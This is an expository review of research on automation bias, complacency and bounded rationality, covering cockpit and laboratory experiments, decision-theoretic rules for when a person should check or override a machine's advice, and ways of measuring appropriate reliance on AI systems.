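# Automation bias and bounded rationality in high-stakes decisions made with machines

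## Automated advice, automation bias and bounded rationality

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. For example, a pilot might see a fire warning for the left engine while that engine's temperature gauge reads normal. The pilot should shut the engine down if the fire is real, but would lose thrust needlessly if it isn't. Checking the other instruments takes a few seconds, during which a real fire would keep burning. If the pilot shuts the engine down because the warning is usually right, and either doesn't look at the gauge or disregards it, the pilot has probably given the warning too much weight.

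The warning system is a decision aid, a system that gives a person an alert, a classification, a forecast or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospital software that flags dangerous drug combinations and a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports for an analyst are also decision aids. Some organisations let the machine propose an action that takes effect only once a person approves it, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. This relies on the person noticing bad proposals, and research on automation bias is largely about when people fail to notice them.

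### Commission errors and omission errors

A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an engine is on fire but the warning light stays off and nobody notices the gauge rising.

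In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described an experiment in which both errors could be counted. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that displayed prompts for events and the responses to make. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate, so the correct policy was to follow the instruments whenever the two disagreed.

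Students who had a decision aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid missed, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had been watching the gauges all along. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. A decision aid can improve a person's results and also cause new errors, so counting those errors is not enough to determine whether the person should have relied on it less.

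These were students with nothing at risk, and pilots in a real cockpit have no guarantee that their gauges are always right. Outside the laboratory it is harder to say what contrary evidence a person had. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count only information that someone with the expertise of the role could, with their best effort, recognise as contradictory. If workload or a badly designed display makes that information practically inaccessible, they do not count the error as automation bias. An operator with three seconds per alert and no second screen may therefore follow a wrong alert without being biased, and the fault then lies with whoever arranged the work.

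### Reliance, trust and faults in the machine

Following a machine is often sensible, so calling it a "bias" requires a standard for when people should follow it. Appropriate reliance means following a machine when it is more likely than its user to be right in the case at hand, and not otherwise. Over-reliance means following it in other cases. Under-reliance means giving its output less weight than its reliability justifies. One well-known form is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount it even though it outperforms them. Older papers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

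Judging by results whether people relied on a machine appropriately can mislead. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The experts replaced their own figure with the machine's in 67 of 560 assisted estimates, which made the answer better 29 times and worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 as "strong" automation bias, in which a person has attended to contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. In the "weak" form, the person never checks.

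A reviewer of their paper objected that an expert with little confidence in their own estimate may be rational to defer. They replied that trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's actual performance, regardless of the user's confidence, and that outcomes show whether it does. This reply seems too hasty, because someone who follows an aid that is right more often than they are will still sometimes make a mistake by following it. The 38 spoiled estimates may include such mistakes.

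Their second argument is better. A loan officer judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with gig-economy incomes, but defers to the score anyway because the system has generally worked well. The officer has therefore ignored a specific reason to discount the score for this applicant.

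Automation bias differs from algorithmic bias, as the same example shows. Algorithmic bias is a systematic fault in a system's outputs, in this case a score biased against one kind of applicant by skewed data. Automation bias is the officer's tendency to accept the score without checking it. Either can occur without the other, since an officer may overrule a skewed score, and an officer who does not check may accept an occasional error from a system with no systematic fault.

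Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use John Lee and Katrina See's standard definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does. The two usually move together, but they diverged among Skitka's students, who guessed on average that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They trusted the aid too little and knew that the gauges were perfect, yet they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Institutions can also lead people to rely on tools they doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them because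 doing so lowered their own professional risk. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

### Whether complacency is a separate phenomenon

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. This resembles the first half of automation bias, and researchers disagree about whether the two are the same phenomenon.

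Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which other researchers had mostly studied separately. They concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. The researchers who discovered automation bias had explained it as a shortcut in judgement, but on Parasuraman and Manzey's analysis it depends on similar attentional processes. Novices and experts showed both. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

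In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tried to distinguish the effects of complacency from those of automation bias. Participants ran a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults perfectly for several trials. The aid then unexpectedly gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate and raised workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The researchers attributed the effect of missing advice to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias.

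This shows that the two failures harm performance to different degrees. It is weaker evidence for two mental processes, because the same lapse in checking could produce both results when a wrong diagnosis supplies a false answer and silence does not. Some of the disagreement is also about classification, since Skitka counts omission errors as automation bias, while Wickens and colleagues classify the effects of missing advice as complacency.

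Better evidence that automation bias differs from complacency comes from people doing a single task. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in tasks such as reading heart traces, even with no second task to draw attention away. If complacency needs competing tasks, some automation bias occurs without it. Complacency, in the sense of forgetting to look, also doesn't describe a pathologist who forms an estimate and then abandons it.

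Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, report that the literature is still divided over the distinction between automation bias and complacency, and they use the terms interchangeably for simplicity. This obscures the difference between how often a person checks the machine, which is complacency, and how much weight they give its output in a decision, which is automation bias. An observer can measure complacency even when nothing goes wrong, but automation bias usually becomes apparent only when the machine has failed.

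### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the classic account of how people decide when they cannot check everything. Economists of his day assumed a chooser who knows every option, can put a value on every outcome and calculates which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing this chooser with one that has only the knowledge and computing power of an actual organism. Bounded rationality is his term for choice under limits of time, knowledge and computation.

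Simon's chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory without ranking them all. It looks at options as they turn up and takes the first satisfactory one instead of searching for the best, which Simon called satisficing. Someone selling a house this way sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without estimating every offer that might come later. The standard can rise when good options come easily and fall when the search drags on.

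A second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), added that a simple rule does well or badly depending on where the chooser lives. Simon imagined an animal that wanders at random until it sees food. If a fraction *p* of places hold food, and each move brings *n* new places into view, the chance of seeing no food in *k* moves is (1 − *p*)^(*nk*). Suppose food lies in one place in 10,000, each move reveals 1,000 places, and the animal can last 100 moves. It then starves about once in 22,000 attempts, and a cleverer search would gain it almost nothing. Make food a hundred times scarcer and the same animal with the same rule starves about nine times in ten. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

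"Accept the alert and move on" is a rule of this sort. It spares people the time, effort and delay of checking a machine's output independently, and it may be hard to improve on where alerts are nearly always right and mistakes do little harm. The habit causes problems when people carry it into a setting that does not suit it. Simon's account explains why people leave some outputs unchecked, but it does not by itself establish how many they should leave unchecked. Later theorists disagree over whether such shortcuts are a concession to human limits or often the better method.

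### From the cockpit to the chatbot

Simon's idea reached automation research partly through social psychology, which had come to describe people as "cognitive misers" who put as little mental effort into a decision as they can. The setting was aviation, where from the 1980s computer displays replaced many of the dials in airliners and computers took over much of the work of navigating and diagnosing faults. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already pointed out, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), that automating a job leaves its operator with the monitoring and the hardest cases. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pilots on a simulated engine fire with an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with a traditional checklist.

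The name "automation bias" goes back to a 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka. *Automation Bias*, a later study of airline-type cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, still called it "recently documented" and traced the errors to the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That wording clearly draws on Simon. In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented Skitka's work with student volunteers as a warning about cockpit design.

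AI systems have since renewed interest in the subject. Of the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, 20 date from 2023 and 2024. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the earlier distinction between omission and commission errors to AI with little change. In one of their cases, which involves no AI, the UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system to wrongfully prosecute 736 of its sub-postmasters for embezzlement, despite substantial evidence that the system was in error.

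Language models fit the definition of a decision aid. A pilot can check a cockpit warning against the gauge next to it, but a chatbot's user often gets the conclusion, the reasons for it and the supporting facts from the same source, and has to look elsewhere for anything that might contradict them.

### Crisis decisions

A crisis is a situation with high stakes, little time, incomplete information and actions that are hard to undo. High stakes make it more valuable to check a machine's alert or advice, but checking takes time, during which a fire, for example, can spread. Because information is incomplete, the check may also be inconclusive. The person then has to rely on what they knew beforehand, above all the base rate (how often the event occurs, before considering any alert or advice) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases in which the machine raises an alert).

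Many high-stakes decisions are not crises in this sense. A doctor reading a routine mammogram can usually ask a colleague to look at the image the next day. The pilot with the fire warning cannot put off the decision that way. An engine may not restart after a shutdown, but waiting is no safer, because the damage a real fire does in the meantime cannot be undone.

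## When it is reasonable to follow a machine

How readily a pilot should act on a fire warning depends on how often such warnings are right, how well the pilot can judge the engine's condition without the warning, and how risky it would be to take time to check the gauges again. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, combines these quantities into a standard for judging the decision regardless of how it turns out. A pilot who meets that standard may still shut down a healthy engine.

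### When the person and the machine disagree

Suppose an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong. Out of 100 cases, they will on average agree on 72 right answers and 2 wrong ones. In the other 26 cases they disagree, and the aid is right in 18 of them, or 69% (18/26). A person who knows nothing more about the case does best by following the aid whenever the two disagree, but will still be wrong in 31% of disagreements.

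Viewed on its own, each of the eight failures would look like a commission error, but no other policy available to this person would have produced fewer mistakes overall.

The answer changes if the person knows something about the particular case. Suppose the gauge is plainly normal and the pilot is 95% sure that there is no fire. The chance that the aid is right and the pilot wrong is then 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The aid is right in only 32% of such disagreements (0.045/0.14), so the pilot should override it. If their errors are independent, the person should override the aid only when their own chance of being right in this case is higher than the aid's, here 90%.

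The 95% has to be a measured success rate, though, not just how sure the user feels. If pilots who report 95% confidence are right in only 85% of those cases, the aid is right in 61% of the disagreements, and they should follow it after all. So the user's confidence does matter, contrary to what Jovchevski and colleagues held, as long as it tracks accuracy. The aid's 90% should be checked too, because it may be an average of 98% on common cases and a much lower rate on unusual ones like the user's.

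Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give a formula in which excessive weight on a machine becomes a single number. In slightly simplified form:

final odds = (person's own evidence)^*α* × (machine's output)^*β* × (prior odds)^*γ*

Each of the first two factors is the probability of that evidence or output if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no. The prior odds are the odds of a yes before the decision-maker sees either. For a rational decision-maker, all three exponents equal 1. If *β* is greater than 1, the person is anchored on the machine, meaning they give its answer too much weight.

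In the pilot's case, with even prior odds, the warning favours a fire by 9 to 1 and the pilot's own evidence opposes it by 19 to 1. Weighted properly, they give odds of 19 to 9 against a fire. With *β* at 1.5, the warning counts as 27 to 1 (9 to the power 1.5), so the odds become 27 to 19 in favour and the pilot shuts down the engine. This pilot has read the gauge and knows how accurate the warning is, and errs only by giving the warning too much weight.

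### Errors that people and machines share

The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but often false. A radiologist and an image classifier may both misread the same blurred scan. If the accuracies stay at 90% and 80%, but both are wrong in 6 cases out of 100 instead of 2, they disagree in only 18 cases, and the aid is right in 14 of those, or 78%. In the extreme case, the aid errs only where the person also errs, so it is right in every disagreement and overriding it can only make the decision worse.

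Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the more accurate party when the two disagree, but they make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. With independent errors, an answer both give is right 97% of the time. With six shared errors, this falls to 93%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and a machine as drawing clues from the same pool. Its overlap coefficient is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The paper proves that, for common ways of scoring errors, the benefit of assistance equals the value of the machine's new information minus a penalty for how badly the person uses it. A perfectly rational person incurs no penalty and can never be worse off for seeing an informative output. Real people can be, for example through correlation neglect, which means treating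 the machine's output as fresh evidence when it partly repeats their own.

For example, suppose (again with illustrative numbers) that a doctor has four equally reliable clues to a patient's blood volume and averages them. An AI system gives an estimate based on two of the same clues. If the doctor treats this estimate as new evidence and weights it by its accuracy, those two clues count double, and the doctor's expected squared error rises by about 11%. The doctor would have done better without the machine, even though it made no unusual mistake and the doctor judged its accuracy correctly.

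Amin and colleagues find that when overlap is low, even people who neglect correlation gain from assistance. At intermediate overlap, a weak system makes their decisions worse, while a sufficiently strong one improves them. At high overlap, the best option is either the person alone or the machine alone, never the two together. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as systems improve, because a better system draws more clues from the same accessible pool, although new sensors or working habits could change it. The result is theoretical and assumes people who know both accuracies exactly and whose only mistake is neglecting correlation. It shows that an accurate aid can do harm, but not how often this happens.

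The formula of Rastogi and colleagues assumes that the person's evidence and the machine's output are independent given the correct answer. When the two overlap, an exponent of 1 on both counts some evidence twice, so the right weight on the machine is lower.

Agreement among several machines raises the same problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people in question-answering teams who started with a correct answer gave it up because of wrong AI advice 1.7% of the time. When the AI systems gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose to more than 10%. Giving more weight to an answer because two systems agree on it is sensible if their errors are independent but much less so if both learned from similar data, and a user usually cannot tell which is the case.

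Users generally don't know how accurate a system is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines a rational decision-maker who is unsure how good the machine's predictions are. If the decision-maker knows exactly how predictions, evidence and outcomes are related, any information the predictions add to the evidence is useful. Without that knowledge, it is much harder to find a rule for using the predictions that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring them. Some apparent under-reliance may therefore be caution about a machine of unknown quality.

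### When a check is worth its cost

So far the person has had to choose between two answers, but often they can also look further before choosing. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would correct the error, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *c* the verification cost, in the same units as *L*. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Checking first reduces this to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* but adds *c*. It therefore pays to check if

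*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With illustrative values of *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.6, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 5, the check reduces the average loss by 12. This is more than *c*, so the person should make the check. If the second instrument is hard to read, which halves *d*, and the person is busy, which doubles *c*, the reduction falls to 6 while *c* rises to 10, and the check is no longer worthwhile. If *L* is then ten times larger, the reduction is 60 and the check is worthwhile again.

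In a crisis, *L* and *c* tend to rise and *d* tends to fall, so whether people should check more or less than usual depends on the crisis.

The rule implies that people should leave some errors uncaught. With the original values, checking costs more than it saves when the machine's error rate is below about 0.8%. A machine that is wrong once in 200 outputs makes five errors over 1,000 outputs, at a total cost of 5,000. Checking every output would cost another 5,000 and catch three of the errors, saving only 3,000. An operator who checks nothing is therefore doing the right thing, but will be responsible for five errors that checking might have prevented.

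But *p* is the chance of error in the present case, and a cue that the machine may be wrong can raise it sharply. If the person notices that a gauge looks odd and *p* jumps from 0.005 to 0.3, the expected saving from a check goes from 3 to 180. The rule allows a general habit of not checking, but not carrying on with that habit after such a cue.

The formula also assumes that checks never do harm. Suppose a check has a 1% chance of leading the person to reject a correct output, at the same loss of 1,000. With a machine that is right 98% of the time, this adds an expected loss of 9.8. The original check then reduces the expected loss by only 2.2 overall, which is less than it costs. When a machine is very accurate, even a slightly unreliable check may not be worth making.

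### Alerts about rare events

When attacks are rare, a warning system can detect nearly all of them, seldom raise a false alarm in harmless periods, and still be wrong most times it sounds. An illustrative system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless periods. If attacks occur in one period out of 10,000, then a million periods contain 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99. The other 999,900 periods produce about 1,000 false alarms. An alert therefore means a 9% chance of an attack (99 out of roughly 1,099). If attacks occur in one period out of 100, an alert from the same system means a 91% chance.

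Knowing that a system is "99% accurate" is of little use to an officer who has no idea of the base rate. Nobody can calculate the base rate of events like nuclear attack from past cases, so the officer has to judge it from the political situation. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, had to make this kind of judgement.

A second alert helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, where a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. If the AI system merely repeated the doctor's reading, the chance would stay at 6.5%.

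How to respond to an alert depends on both the probability of an attack and the harm each possible mistake would do. A 9% chance of attack is ample reason to wake the commander or move people to shelter, because those steps do little harm if the alarm is false. It would be a terrible reason to launch missiles, since there is a 91% chance that nobody has attacked. Someone can therefore consistently order people to shelter and refuse to launch in response to the same alert.

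### Measuring appropriate reliance

To apply this standard in experiments, researchers usually record a person's answer before and after they see the machine's advice, then sort the cases by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible results when the person's first answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the machine's. If the person was wrong and the machine right, the person either switches (correct AI reliance) or doesn't (incorrect self-reliance). If the person was right and the machine wrong, the person either switches (over-reliance) or doesn't (correct self-reliance). If they agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the machine.

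Reliance can be scored by how often people use good advice and how often they resist bad advice, each as a share of their opportunities to do so. On this view, the ideal is a perfect score on both. In line with this, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. By a similar count, *AI, Take the Wheel* found more under-reliance than over-reliance, and its teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from advice.

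This ideal may be unattainable. In the earlier example, the aid is right 90% of the time, and the person is right 80% of the time and has no further information. The person will make the fewest mistakes by following the aid in every disagreement. But doing so scores 100% for using good advice and 0% for resisting bad advice, which makes the person look severely over-reliant.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment. The appropriate level is the rational decision-maker's level in the same task. A higher level is over-reliance and a lower one is under-reliance.

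However, a person can follow the machine the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. In another hypothetical example, a person and a machine disagree on 100 cases. Sixty are familiar cases, where the machine is right 80% of the time, and 40 are odd cases, where it is right 30% of the time. A rational person who can tell the two kinds apart follows the machine on the familiar cases, overrides it on the odd ones, and gets 76 right. The table compares this policy with three others.

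| Policy | Times the machine is followed | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it on familiar cases only | 60 | 76 |
| Follow it on familiar cases and 10 odd ones | 70 | 72 |
| Always follow it | 100 | 60 |
| Follow it on 60 cases chosen at random | 60 | 52 |

The person who follows the machine 70 times relies on it too much but loses only four correct answers, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The person who chooses at random follows the machine exactly as often as they should but loses 24 correct answers, which they call discrimination loss. To compare tasks, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by what a rational person could gain over always trusting themselves or always trusting the machine, whichever is better.

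Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI system about as accurate as themselves. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused people to over-rely on the system. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed it more often than a rational person would, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that always following it would have produced better results than they achieved with any form of assistance. Even a rational person would have gained little from adding a human opinion, so the experiment was a poor test of teamwork.

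These findings rest on an estimate of how well a rational person could have done. The main estimate treats the experimental data as though they revealed the true probabilities, so it is too high and probably makes the discrimination loss too high as well. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative estimate supported their conclusions. Using the framework also requires data on what people would have answered unaided, which accident investigators seldom have.

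*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a measure closer to the idea of neglected evidence. Its "agent-complementary information value" is the amount by which a piece of information could improve on the decisions people made. If a rational observer who knew the pilots' decisions could do much better by also reading the gauge, then the pilots failed to use useful information from it. It is hard to accuse them of ignoring the gauge if reading it would add almost nothing.

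All of this works best when the machine gives a single answer that the user can accept or reject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most existing measures are designed for this case, because they come from experiments with systems that predict a label. Of the measures it considers, only the weight of advice extends to numerical answers. It is the distance people move their own estimate towards the machine's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A chatbot's reply may contain twenty claims and an argument, and the user may adopt some of these and half-remember others. It isn't obvious what the level of reliance would be in that case.

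### Whether automation bias is irrational

Automation bias means giving a machine more weight than is justified, so it is unreasonable by definition. People disagree about what can justify that weight. Many everyday shortcuts are unjustified if only reliability and evidence count, but some of them are the best a person could do if the time and effort needed to gather and think about evidence also count.

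Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded the "heuristics and biases" research programme, took the first position. They accepted that heuristics, or mental shortcuts, usually serve people well, but they measured judgements against the rules of probability and logic and called systematic departures from those rules biases. One example was anchoring, in which people who start from a figure they are given adjust away from it too little. On this view, a pilot who has seen the normal gauge and gives the warning too much weight has made an error of judgement, even if we can explain how it came about.

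Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and persistent critic of that programme, asks instead whether a heuristic suits the environment in which people use it. This idea, called "ecological rationality", develops Simon's argument about the searching animal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* groups Gigerenzer with Simon among those who change the standard of rationality to fit limited agents. It describes Kahneman and Tversky as holding that people fail to meet the existing standard.

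Gigerenzer's more surprising claim is that ignoring information can improve accuracy, even when using it would take no effort. Using all the information requires estimating how much each item matters, and estimates based on little experience will be poor. In the table's crude illustration, always following the machine gets 60 answers right, while overriding it with no skill at choosing when gets 52. People who cannot tell unusual cases from familiar ones are therefore better off always following the machine. But conditions can change without warning, and a software update or a failed sensor can make this habit dangerous long before anyone has enough experience to notice.

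Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, keep the idea of an optimum but count the cost of reaching it. A heuristic is "resource-rational" if no other that the person's brain could carry out does better in that environment, once the cost is included. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) states the quantity to maximise as

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

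The checking rule is a special case with only two heuristics, "accept" and "check first". The theory also treats anchoring as rational rather than as an error in reasoning. Rastogi and colleagues report that Lieder and others explained insufficient adjustment as a rational trade-off between accuracy and time, since each further adjustment takes effort and eventually improves the answer too little to justify it. Kahneman and Tversky could accept that description of the behaviour and still call the answer biased.

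An old difficulty for theories of this kind is that working out the best use of limited thought may itself take more thought than the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths do not require people to work this out afresh each time. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes how the task can be reduced to choosing among procedures a person has already learned. An experienced pilot, for example, cross-checks engine warnings out of habit, without having to work out in the cockpit whether to do so.

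The same argument arose over complacency. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray insisted that missing a fault does not prove an operator was complacent. Researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer with the same duties would have looked at the display, then show that the operator looked less often. Suppose that, given everything else there is to watch, the best schedule is one glance a minute. The ideal observer will then miss two-thirds of the faults that show for only 20 seconds.

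*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency partly as monitoring below a "normative rate". It notes that researchers have often measured complacency as a missed or slowly detected failure, the practice Moray objected to. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to define ideal monitoring for a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people using automation of constant reliability monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time. Its developers considered this inconsistent with the idea that complacency explained the participants' poor performance.

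In that model, the best sampling strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. The checking rule above calls for fewer checks of a more reliable machine. Both can be right under their own assumptions about costs, so whether someone counts as complacent depends on a cost function that the researcher has to choose and defend.

The most serious objection to this approach is that it can make any error look rational by assuming that avoiding the error would have taken too much effort. In the first checking example, the check was worth 12. If an operator skips it, a sympathetic theorist can conclude that avoiding the mental effort was worth more than 12 to them, and if another operator checks, that it was worth less. No behaviour could then count as irrational, so calling behaviour rational would convey nothing. A theorist can also excuse an error by choosing the environment in which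 to judge it, because a habit that was disastrous in one emergency may have been the best available over a career of quiet flights.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complained that what Lieder and Griffiths present as a research method sometimes turns into the claim that people really are resource-rational. A researcher may assume an optimum to discover what limits people, but cannot then report that assumption as a finding. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, found the method convincing but not its use as a standard of rationality. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* similarly allows that "rational, given resource constraints" may be sound as a method.

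The best reply is to estimate the effort of checking and the loss from an error before looking at the behaviour, or to vary them and see whether behaviour changes accordingly. The checking rule can be tested because it predicts that people will check more when the loss rises, checking becomes easier or the machine becomes less reliable. If the stakes rise tenfold and an operator's checking doesn't change, the effort of checking can't excuse this unless that effort also rose tenfold or the expected loss was still too small to justify checking.

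The aided students in Skitka's experiment had reason to check more than they did. The unaided group's results show that watching the gauges was feasible, and the aided group underrated the aid, which under the checking rule makes checking more worthwhile. But with *L* close to zero, hardly any check was worth the effort, so a student who followed the aid to save effort may have been rational. Laboratory evidence for irrationality often has this weakness because the stakes are low.

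Saving time and effort is a much better excuse for failing to look at evidence than for disregarding it once seen. A pilot can save a few seconds by not glancing at the gauge, but after the glance, using the reading takes no more time. A defender of resource rationality can say that combining two conflicting signals also takes effort. Rastogi and colleagues provide some support for this, having found in an online experiment that giving people more time reduced their anchoring on an AI system's answer. But that defence applies only while time or attention is short. It does not excuse someone who has the contrary reading in front of them, understands it and has plenty of time, but still gives the machine too much weight.

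## Monitoring a machine that is almost always right

Skipping a gauge check usually does no harm, because the warning system usually works. Suppose an airline fits its aircraft with a new fire-warning system. For the first few flights, the pilot checks the engine gauges every minute or so, and they always match the system. The checks start to seem pointless, and the pilot spends the time on the radio, the route and the weather. Then a sensor fails. An engine catches fire, and its temperature climbs for several minutes while the warning light stays off. Nothing prompts the pilot to look at the gauge, so they notice the fire late, perhaps from a loss of thrust, or only when the engine fails.

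Everything in this story except the broken sensor and the fire also happens on flights where nothing goes wrong. On those flights, the pilot gets no sign of having checked too little, and may have checked enough, since a very reliable system needs few checks. In an experiment, the researcher decides when the machine fails and can see who was still monitoring it.

### Where the attention goes

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes,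 participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

People seem to stop watching a machine partly because its performance is steady, and not only because it is good, as is often said. Some of the people in the constant condition had an automated routine that was consistently poor. Changing performance gives people repeated reasons to look at the machine again, whereas with steady performance they may settle into a fixed pattern of checking, whether or not it suits the machine's error rate.

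When monitoring was the only task, participants detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and boredom alone does not explain why busy participants missed them. Boredom does matter over longer periods. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Even with nothing else to do, they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A pilot faces it on a long, quiet cruise, and faces competing tasks on a busy approach.

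Skitka's simulated flights, which she also published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, gave no sign that people do better at their other tasks with the attention an aid saves them. The aided students missed more of the unprompted events than the unaided ones, yet they were no better at keeping the symbol on its moving target. They also found the session just as difficult and reported putting in as much effort. The aid did improve their responses to the 88 events on which it worked properly, where they averaged 83.03 correct responses against 71.85 for the unaided group.

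The students may have come to treat a prompt as their cue to look at the gauges. They could have done this without believing that the aid would always prompt them, which would explain how they underestimated its reliability and still missed so much when it gave no prompt.

Alberdi (2009) reviews errors made with alerting systems and warns that the word "over-reliance" can hide the variety of causes behind omission errors. Training and new procedures are the favoured remedies, but they do not address all of these causes. For example, telling people that the aid is fallible, which Skitka's students already knew, may not help much if the problem is a habit of looking only when prompted.

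### Failures that hardly ever happen

People also miss rare things when no machine is helping them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in images resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who repeatedly find nothing tend to give up each search sooner.

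Some of these misses happen because people get into a rhythm of pressing the "nothing there" key and press it too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people seldom missed rare targets if they could take back their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people given the same chance still missed many targets in harder, luggage-like images. A second chance lets people correct a hasty key press, but it doesn't help if they stopped searching before reaching the target.

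A warning system that catches most problems makes the remaining ones rarer among the cases a person still has to check. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon and that a machine flags 95 of them without any false alarms. The person who inspects the other 9,905 bags is looking for 5 weapons, or about one in 2,000 bags instead of one in 100. A better machine would leave even fewer weapons, making it harder for the inspector to keep looking properly.

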